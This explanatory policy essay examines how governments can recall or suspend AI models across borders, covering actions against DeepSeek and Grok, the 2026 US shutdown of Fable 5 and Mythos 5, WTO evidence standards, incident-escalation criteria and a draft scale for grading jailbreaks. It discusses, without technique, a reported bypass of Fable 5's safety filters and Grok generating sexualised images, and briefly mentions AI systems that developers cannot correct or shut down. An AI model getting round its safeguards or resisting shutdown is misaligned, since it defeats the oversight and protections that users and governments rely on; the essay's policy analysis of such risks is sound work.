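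According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said they came from a framework the company had promoted since June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", promised to revise it, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

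A court could guard against officials who make mistakes or use a safety power to punish a company they dislike. The FRONTIER Act addresses this risk by limiting how long an order lasts and banning a second provisional order on the same facts. That seems better for emergencies, because a wrongful order would cost a company at most a few weeks of sales before a hearing, while a dangerous model could do irreversible harm in that time.

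The bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) is also meant to stop developers from evading an order by altering the model. Unless the order provides otherwise, the order covers versions that someone has trained further, compressed or merged with another model, and new models trained largely on the banned one's output. But it binds only the developer, related companies and people who knowingly act with them. Someone with no connection to the developer who downloaded an open-weight copy before the order would probably be free to keep using it.

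### Britain, China and South Korea

Britain has no general power to recall an AI model. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 let authorities order the recall of dangerous consumer products, but they were written for physical goods and probably don't cover a hosted chatbot. Ministers can recall medical devices, including software, under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will let them suspend or withdraw a self-driving car's authorisation once the authorisation scheme is running.

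Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 could apply to some foreign chatbots, such as those that search the web. If such a service seriously breaks the act's rules on illegal content or on protecting children, the regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to make internet providers block it in Britain. This would stop most British users from using the service, but the act wasn't designed for a model that hacks computers or gives a doctor a wrong diagnosis.

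China's rules distinguish between domestic and foreign services. Under Article 21 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious. Under Article 20, if a foreign service reaches users in mainland China unlawfully, the cyberspace regulator can have other organisations take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. The Interim Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so they don't themselves provide for recalling a Chinese model from customers abroad.

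South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Article 40 lets the science minister investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. Disobeying the order carries a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That sum is trivial for a frontier developer, so compliance would depend mostly on the company's wish to stay on good terms with Korea.

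### Where the service actually stops

The legal reach of an order is the set of people and activities it binds. Its practical reach is the set of places where the service stops, and this can be much wider or narrower than its legal reach.

Suppose the United States and Japan each order an American developer to stop offering a hosted model. The American government can punish the executives, seize the company's assets and order the engineers who run the servers to switch the model off. If they do, customers in Japan lose access along with those in the United States. Japan can fine the company's Japanese subsidiary and may be able to have the service blocked. The developer can satisfy Japan by refusing Japanese accounts, but the model will keep running everywhere else, and some people in Japan will still reach it through a foreign connection.

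An order can also affect more people than it legally covers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't easily tell which users were foreign nationals, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) explains.

The reach of the EU's orders falls between that of the United States and Japan. Its definitions of withdrawal and recall concern the EU market, so a developer could obey a request under Article 93 by cutting off EU customers. But the market is large, and a developer that has to change its model to stay there may prefer to run one corrected version worldwide. The EU therefore probably has more influence over how companies build models than over whether a model stays available in India.

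A country that hosts data centres has some power too. Finland could order a data centre on its territory to stop running a model, but the developer could move the work to servers in another country within hours if it had spare capacity there.

How much a local order helps depends on who is using the dangerous system. If a diagnostic model misses tumours, Japan can protect its patients by making Japanese hospitals stop using it. But if criminals in another country use a model to attack Japanese hospitals, blocking it in Japan won't stop them. In that case only the developer, or a government that can compel it, can remove the danger.

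For most hosted frontier models, the government that can order a worldwide shutdown is in Washington or Beijing. Other states can find a flaw, publish it and ask for action, but they can't force the service to stop worldwide or keep it running if the developer's own government orders it off. In 2019, countries that distrusted the FAA could ban the Boeing 737 MAX from their airspace, which fully protected the people below. Blocking an AI model at the border would not fully protect a country from an attacker who uses the model from abroad.

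Even the developer's home government loses most of its power to recall a model once the weights are public. China could order a Chinese company to shut down its hosted service, but if the company had published the model, servers in Texas could keep running it. The leading American developers keep their strongest models on servers they control or on those of American cloud companies, so the United States has more power than China to recall models worldwide.

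## What happened when governments cut off AI services used in other countries?

In June 2026 the United States used its power over American developers, and Anthropic switched off two of its models everywhere. Governments that had earlier tried to stop foreign AI services could act only within their own borders. Several governments had similar complaints about DeepSeek in 2025, and several did about Grok in January 2026, but they mostly dealt with them separately.

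### DeepSeek and users' data

The Chinese company DeepSeek attracted users around the world with its chatbot app in January 2025. Privacy regulators objected to how the company handled users' data, much of which it stored in China. None of the Italian, Korean and German actions described here was about how the model behaved.

Italy acted first. Its data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and didn't fall under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On 30 January, before finishing its investigation, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, effective on receipt. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists several breaches, including inadequate information for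 users and the lack of a representative in the EU.

Because a chatbot must process a question to answer it, the order effectively told DeepSeek to stop serving people in Italy. But the Garante found that day that the website still worked for people who had already registered. The Garante could threaten fines and criminal penalties, but these are hard to enforce against a company with no office in the EU. The order also didn't reach copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models on people's own computers, though these didn't raise the regulator's concern because they can run without sending data to China.

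DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea, which asked less of it. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The commission had found that user information was going to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service during an inspection. Korean app stores stopped offering the app at 6 p.m. on 15 February.

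According to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*, people who already had the app or used the website could keep using them, and an official conceded that blocking these users would be difficult. The commission called this a suspension, but it was closer to what the EU AI Act calls a withdrawal.

The commission published its findings in April. Among other things, it recommended that DeepSeek delete the user prompts it had sent to a company called Volcano, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations, published a privacy policy in Korean, and returned to the app stores on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued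 investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November.

On 6 May, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to make its data transfers to China lawful, stop them, or remove its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. She had coordinated the notice with three other German states (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Apple and Google had to review the notice but didn't have to remove the app, and both refused to. Her office planned to file a complaint about the refusals, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025*.

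The legal scholar Theodore Christakis thinks she used the wrong legal procedure. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, he argues that a foreign company that collects data directly from European users isn't making a "transfer" under European regulators' own guidelines, so the alleged breach may not exist. He also prefers a binding DSA order, which a company can appeal, as a last resort against companies that won't cooperate. The second objection matters more for recalls, because the non-binding notice left Apple and Google to settle a dispute between a regulator and another company, and they had little reason to side with the regulator.

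European regulators discussed DeepSeek together after Italy had acted. On 11 February they agreed to coordinate through an existing task force on ChatGPT and to set up a quick response team for urgent cases. According to the minutes (EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting*, 2025), the team would not limit any authority's power to act alone. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores in January, but four months after the meeting Berlin's regulator, enforcing the same regulation as Italy's, was still trying to get it removed from German ones. The Korean commission planned to strengthen cooperation at a global meeting of privacy regulators in Seoul that September, seven months after it had secured its own suspension (Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*).

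### Grok and sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photos on request to make people appear undressed. Grok produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day, making them the first countries to block it, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). Indonesian officials said that Grok lacked effective safeguards and that sexual deepfakes could violate people's privacy and image rights. Malaysia's regulator had already demanded stronger safeguards from X and xAI that month, and it described the block as a preventive measure while legal proceedings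 continued. By then xAI had limited image generation to paying users, which satisfied neither government. The Philippines also blocked Grok (RTHK, *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026).

Britain and the EU opened investigations and left the service running. Ofcom announced its investigation on 12 January, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's global revenue or a court order blocking the site. On 26 January the Commission began examining whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act impose these duties (Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026)). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October,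 and in December Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as a test of whether the EU could enforce its existing law.

The blocks ended much sooner, after the companies made promises. Malaysia restored access to Grok after nearly two weeks, once its regulator had confirmed that X had added safeguards, according to APSN (2026). After X gave a written commitment, Indonesia restored access on 1 February but reserved the right to suspend Grok again. xAI had told the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market and exclude pornography entirely (The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*).

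| Action | Legal ground | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against DeepSeek | GDPR rules on transparency, security and local representation | 30 January 2025 | App already gone from stores; website still worked for registered users that day |
| South Korea against DeepSeek | Personal information law | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | No new downloads from app stores |
| Berlin against DeepSeek | GDPR rules on data transfers, through a DSA notice | 27 June 2025 | Apple and Google refused to remove the app |
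| Indonesia against Grok | Privacy and image rights | 10 January to 1 February 2026 | Access blocked |
| Malaysia against Grok | Misuse to create obscene and non-consensual images | From 11 January 2026, for nearly two weeks | Access blocked |
| Britain against X over Grok | Duty to protect users from illegal content | From 12 January 2026 | Investigation, with the service still running |
| EU against X over Grok | DSA duties to assess and reduce risk | From 26 January 2026 | Investigation, with the service still running |

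Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* also reports that French authorities raided X's Paris offices, Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline, and India demanded compliance reports. The governments had no diplomatic channel for a rapid joint response. According to the article, xAI stopped Grok from making the images only in places where they were illegal.

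Country-by-country compliance is a poor remedy for this kind of harm. After Indonesia's block, a man in a country without one could still have digitally undressed a woman in Jakarta in a photo and posted it on X, where her colleagues might see it. But many governments complained within a few weeks and, without planning it, may together have put more pressure on xAI than any of them could have alone.

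### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | A US executive order sets up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
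| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that somebody would probably find one eventually.

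Within three days of the release, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers. Bracy writes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had told the government himself.

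The two sides disagree about the phone calls that followed on Friday 12 June. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accuses the company of "recklessness" and of not taking the government's concerns seriously. The official says Anthropic claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to the source, officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Another official, whom Bracy quotes from Politico, said the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

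All of these sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell who behaved worse. But both sides say the government wanted Anthropic to act voluntarily before it used its legal powers. They mainly disagree about whether the government gave the company enough information to justify taking the model down.

#### What an "is-informed" letter does

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter, a notice in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Export rules are usually public and apply to everyone, but with a letter the department can impose a requirement on one company immediately and in private. It has often used such letters to stop American firms from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.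 A public rule often follows such a letter.

The letter to Anthropic was far broader. It required the company to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic would have needed a licence, for example, to let a Canadian nurse in Seattle use Fable 5 to tidy up a spreadsheet.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. An order based on users' location instead of their nationality would have been easier to apply selectively, since a company can usually tell roughly where a request comes from. But people can disguise their location, and such an order would not have covered a foreign spy working in the United States.

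Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The law firm considers the letter new in several ways:

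- The department had earlier extended controls to a model's weights, but apparently never to the model itself.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code.
- It relied on a rule about particular countries to restrict foreign nationals of every country.

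Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. But Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The department lifted the controls while an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada was asking a court to cancel the letter.

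#### How serious was the finding?

Officials believed that the bypass gave ordinary Fable 5 users the cyber abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5. If they were right, they had good reason to act quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and if Amazon had found the bypass within days, others might too.

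Anthropic said the finding was much narrower. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence and that other public models could do the same things. Anthropic's later tests, reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's account, then, removing Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little capability.

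Anthropic also said that Fable 5's filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It thinks the bypass let through only requests within that margin. It argued that if regulators recalled models over findings like this, no developer could release a new model.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Nearly 80 outside cybersecurity executives and specialists broadly supported the conclusion in an open letter that Bracy describes, saying that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

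On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the finding itself. That doesn't mean officials were unreasonable to worry on the first day, before anyone had published a careful comparison. They could have asked for a few days' suspension while testers made one. The letter instead had no public end date or conditions for lifting it.

Just Security's legal analysis notes speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, since it had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Amodei later met President Trump at the G7 summit in France, and Trump then said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat. This suggests the dispute was partly about the company's relations with the government, though it doesn't prove that officials invented the safety concern.

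### How the models came back

On 26 June the department sent a second letter, which let trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mayer Brown reports that on the same day another developer, at the government's request, launched new models only to a small group of partners. The government may need to send few further letters now that it has shown it can restrict access to models this way.

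Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter to stop the bypass. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers the requests Fable 5 can't. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing institute, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers consider both "extraordinarily strong". The company's summary of their view supports the return of Fable 5, but it also means that testers in the Commerce Department, which had issued the letter, thought highly of the safeguards in place when the letter was issued.

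Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It promised to work towards a voluntary industry standard too, and has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for grading jailbreaks. Anthropic hopes that this could become a template for cooperation between countries, but it made none of these commitments to the British government or the EU.

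The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove. Fable 5 returned the next day, almost 19 days after the shutdown. When the controls ended, Anthropic and the government were still discussing how to expand access to Mythos 5 to other partners, including those abroad.

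### How allies reacted

European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access without notice and didn't know when they would get it back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). It isn't clear how much ENISA lost. The same article says that it had only been in talks about using Mythos, while German Marshall Fund's July analysis, *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, says that the EU had reached an agreement on access in early June. In either case, ENISA couldn't use the model.

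The Commission raised the matter with the White House, since Anthropic couldn't legally restore access by itself. The Next Web reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. There is little sign that the talks between Brussels and Washington changed the outcome. American organisations regained access first, and access returned generally after Anthropic had satisfied the US government. In July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which aims to strengthen Europe's own ability to evaluate models and to arrange secure access to advanced ones.

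Politicians in allied countries were blunter. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, said that a country that relies on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off the model while British researchers were studying it and British hospitals were piloting it. These reactions strengthened calls for Europe to build its own models.

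Security experts worried more about defenders. In the open letter, they argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so it was dangerous to take the best American model away from network defenders without a good reason. They also asked the government to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process in future. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied experts had called for an end to the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund. The think tank adds that trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists survived because they had worked together for years.

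### What other governments knew and could decide

Allied governments had no public warning of the shutdown, and there is no published account of Washington showing any of them Amazon's report before it acted. It may have contacted some of them confidentially. But Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, was asking for an exemption afterwards, which suggests it may have had little say beforehand.

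In the Airbus recall, airlines learned from the European directive what was wrong and what to do. A British hospital that lost Fable 5 at about 10:20 on a Friday night received no comparable notice from the American government. It had to work out from Anthropic's statement and press reports that the concern was misuse by attackers rather than errors in the answers its doctors had received. Nobody could tell the hospital how long it would need other arrangements.

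The governments that acted against DeepSeek and Grok didn't give other countries much say either. But if Indonesia blocked Grok by mistake, that mainly hurt Indonesians, who could complain to their own government. The American decision hurt people in Britain and Japan, who had no vote in it.

The British institute's testing before the launch doesn't seem to have influenced the decision either to restrict Fable 5 or to bring it back. The Americans may not have disagreed with its results. The institute and the other testers had found no universal jailbreak, and Amazon had found what Anthropic considers a narrow one, so both results could be correct. Lutnick couldn't have judged from a British report of strong safeguards whether this particular gap was dangerous.

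The institute could still have helped after Amazon's discovery, because it knew Fable 5's safeguards and had tested models from several other companies. If Washington had sent it the report on 12 June, it might have been able to check within days whether weaker models could do the same, and its answer would have been harder to dismiss as self-interested than Anthropic's. No agreement required the United States to ask. Even if the two countries had formally recognised each other's test results, Britain would still have lost access to Fable 5 that night unless the agreement had also covered how either country could stop a model the other was using.

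## What evidence should justify an international recall?

American officials restricted Fable 5 because of one report, and Anthropic replied that the report showed nothing new. Neither side could cite an agreed standard for how much evidence a suspension needs. Trade law has had such a standard since 1995 for restrictions that protect people, animals and plants from contaminated food, pests and disease.

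### Acting before the evidence is complete

The WTO's SPS Agreement sets the standard. Under Article 2.2, a government may not maintain a restriction of this kind "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient, letting a government adopt a provisional measure based on the relevant information it has. The government must then seek the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

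A dispute between the United States and Japan, which ended in 1999, shows how WTO judges apply both articles. Japan wanted to keep out the codling moth, whose larvae eat fruit. American exporters killed the moth by fumigating their fruit. Japan accepted this treatment only for varieties on which they had tested it, so an exporter who had proved that it worked on one variety of apple had to prove it again for another.

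The judges looked for a "rational or objective relationship" between Japan's rule and the evidence. Independent experts knew of no evidence that a fruit's variety changed how well the treatment worked, so Japan lost under Article 2.2 for apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts. Japan also argued that its rule was provisional. It lost on that point under Article 5.7 because it had not tried to find out whether variety mattered or reviewed the rule in the four years since the agreement took effect, although the missing information would have been fairly easy to collect.

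In a later dispute about apples, the judges added that a provisional measure is justified only when the evidence is too thin for an adequate risk assessment, not whenever some uncertainty remains. Without a limit like this, a government could suspend almost any AI model, because testers will be uncertain about all of them for years.

The SPS Agreement doesn't cover the dangers of AI models, so its test would apply to them only if states chose to adopt it. Much of the test would work for AI. Evidence that a model misreads X-rays would justify stopping hospitals from using it to read them, but not stopping accountants from using it for tax returns. A government that suspends a model on thin evidence should have to start testing at once and say when it will review the decision. Requiring every version of a model to be retested from scratch would resemble Japan's rule, but it is more reasonable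 for AI because a small change to a model can have unexpected effects.

The pace would have to be much faster than for fruit, where four years was too long. Even four weeks may be too long for a hosted model with hundreds of millions of users. Evidence about a model also goes out of date much faster than evidence about moths, because attackers look for ways around the model's safeguards.

### When other governments should get involved

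*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific test for AI. An assessor works through eight criteria and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments should mobilise together, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

| | What the assessor asks | What follows |
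|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause of the incident? | Discard if it clearly wasn't |
| 2 | Is the system outside the rules' scope, for example because it is military? | The researchers propose no exclusions |
| 3 | Does the incident meet one of three conditions for immediate action? | Escalate if it does |
| 4 | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | If so, add up the harm and assess them together |
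| 5 | Has any one kind of harm reached Level 4 or 5? | Escalate if it has |
| 6 | Has harm occurred in several countries, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate if it has occurred in several, or if containing it needs action abroad; some milder cases get an alert |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate if it does |
| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a serious weakness that other systems may share? | Alert if it did, otherwise discard |

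The third criterion can be met without confirmed harm. It applies if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained, or if the developer can't be sure that it can correct the system or shut it down. The researchers' reason is that no single organisation can see the whole chain of events. A developer may discover that someone has copied its model, but it won't see what the thief does with the copy in another country. Under a similar rule in public health, countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

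Harm has five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Substantial harm requires intervention. Assessors separately grade each kind of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss or damage to privacy. For the fourth criterion, they look back about 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, 60 days for incidents involving similar uses or users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models, which takes longest to notice.

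#### Results on ten real incidents

The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including a cyber-espionage campaign in which Chinese-linked attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two led to alerts. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. They reported the problem before anyone was known to have exploited it.

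The researchers discarded the other three. These included an alleged plot in India to make the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets. They estimated the harm in the Israeli case at Level 5 but discarded it as military, which is odd because they say they exclude no domains.

The criteria also fit Grok's sexualised images poorly. At its peak Grok was producing about 6,700 an hour, but the Level 4 descriptions mostly cover tangible losses, and the scale gives no extra weight to child victims. The case still led to escalation, which the paper attributes in one passage to the combined severity of the incidents. In another, it says that no kind of harm reached Level 4 and that the spread across borders was decisive. If the people who designed the criteria can explain one case in two ways, officials in different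 countries will probably disagree as well.

Ongoing harms pose another problem because they could cause permanent escalation, which would soon become meaningless. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of serious mental distress, such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on a normal level for such harms and escalating when they rise above it by more than a set amount.

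Ten hand-picked incidents are enough to show where the criteria break down, but not how often they would give the right answer.

#### Gaps in European and Californian law

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They found that the criteria in both laws mostly require confirmed harm. SB 53, for example, covers the theft of model weights only if it leads to confirmed harm.

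Both laws also tend to treat incidents individually. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, so a thousand smaller frauds with the same cause would not count as a catastrophe. The AI Act mentions patterns but doesn't explain how to detect them.

Some European legal terms are hard to apply quickly. An engineer would need legal advice to decide whether an incident infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The researchers want regulators to agree in advance on measurable signs that such a breach has probably happened. They also point out that the AI Act treats irreversibility as a separate factor only for damage to critical infrastructure, that SB 53 doesn't mention it, and that neither law imposes a general duty to report near misses.

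#### Escalation and recall are separate decisions

Based on the public facts, the Fable 5 bypass would not have led to escalation. Nobody had reported any harm, and a jailbreak that helps with hacking isn't one of the three conditions for immediate action. The last criterion might have led to an alert to allied governments if officials were right about the danger, but assessors would have discarded the case if Anthropic was right.

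An incident can also warrant escalation without justifying a recall. A Russian network flooded the internet with false articles so that AI models would learn from them, and an audit found that ten major chatbots repeated its claims 33% of the time. Governments had good reason to discuss this together, but suspending one of the ten would have achieved little. Before recalling a model, governments need to know how much its removal would reduce the danger.

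### Grading a jailbreak

On 30 June 2026, the day the export controls ended, Anthropic outlined the scale it was drafting with other companies for grading jailbreaks. The fuller draft it published soon afterwards covers only cyber misuse. Assessors score each jailbreak on four criteria.

| | Scores high if | Scores low if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It significantly speeds up the work of experts | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same |
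| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find it online | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

The total determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 without further assessment. According to Anthropic, assessors can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if, for example, the developer has no quick fix or attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one.

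Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would be rated level 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

By this reasoning, the Fable 5 bypass would probably get level 0 too, since Anthropic found that weaker models could match it. The comparison with other models is sound, because removing a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Still, it is fair to be suspicious of the scale, since one side of the dispute wrote it and it supports that side.

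The draft doesn't address a weakness in the comparison. Suppose three companies each release a model that can find flaws no earlier tool could find. A jailbreak of any one model adds almost nothing to what attackers can do with the other two, so each company can cite its competitors' models and report level 0, even though the three releases have increased the danger.

#### Who does the grading

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar system that grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

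Outsiders can often check a CVSS score themselves, because the flaw and the formula are usually public. With a jailbreak, the developer may be the only one with details of the technique, logs of who has used it and access to the unprotected model. The developer also loses money if the jailbreak is graded as severe.

Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he reports that even with those contacts, developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own deadlines for fixing it, and don't guarantee that they will act. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy paper, proposes that government agencies set the danger levels and the safeguards each level requires, much as they do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle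 pathogens.

A government scale would deal with the conflict of interest, but other countries might not trust it either, especially if that government were in a dispute with the developer. It would probably be better for the developer and an outside institute to grade each jailbreak separately and give both scores to the governments concerned. Those governments could then start by testing the jailbreaks whose two scores differ most.

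Neither the June outline nor the fuller draft specifies what severity level should lead to a suspension. Anthropic promises only to begin preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. Even if they did, a severity grade alone couldn't determine whether to suspend a system, because it doesn't account for the losses a suspension would cause.

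### When a suspension is worth its cost

Suppose that suspending a model does its users 5 units of harm a day, and that leaving it on does 50 units of harm a day if the reported danger is real. If officials think the probability that the danger is real is *p*, the expected harm from leaving the model on is 50*p* a day. Suspension is worthwhile when 50*p* is greater than 5, or when *p* is above 10%.

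Now suppose that weaker models already give attackers nearly the same help, so that this model adds only 2 units of harm a day. Suspension would then do 5 units of harm to prevent 2, so it isn't worthwhile even if officials are certain of the danger. This is why the dispute over whether other models could match Fable 5 mattered so much.

The numbers are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the circumstances.

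| Situation | Suspend if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| The basic case | 10% |
| Weaker models give nearly the same help | Never |
| Three equally capable models, all suspended together at a cost of 15 a day | 30% |
| Suspension stops only half the harm, because some attackers have copies | 20% |
| A filter costing 1 a day would stop 80% of the harm | 40% |
| Each day of exposure does 50 units of damage on each of ten days, and nobody can stop it | 1% |

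The three-model case corrects the weakness in the jailbreak scale. Suspending one model achieves almost nothing, but suspending all three would remove the whole danger. Only governments acting together could do that if the models belong to companies in different countries, and nobody could do it if one is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The filter prevents 40 of the 50 units, so a full suspension would cost 4 more units per day to prevent only the other 10. Officials should therefore use the filter alone when the probability is between 2.5% and 40%. A government that proposes a recall should explain why a smaller measure wouldn't be enough.

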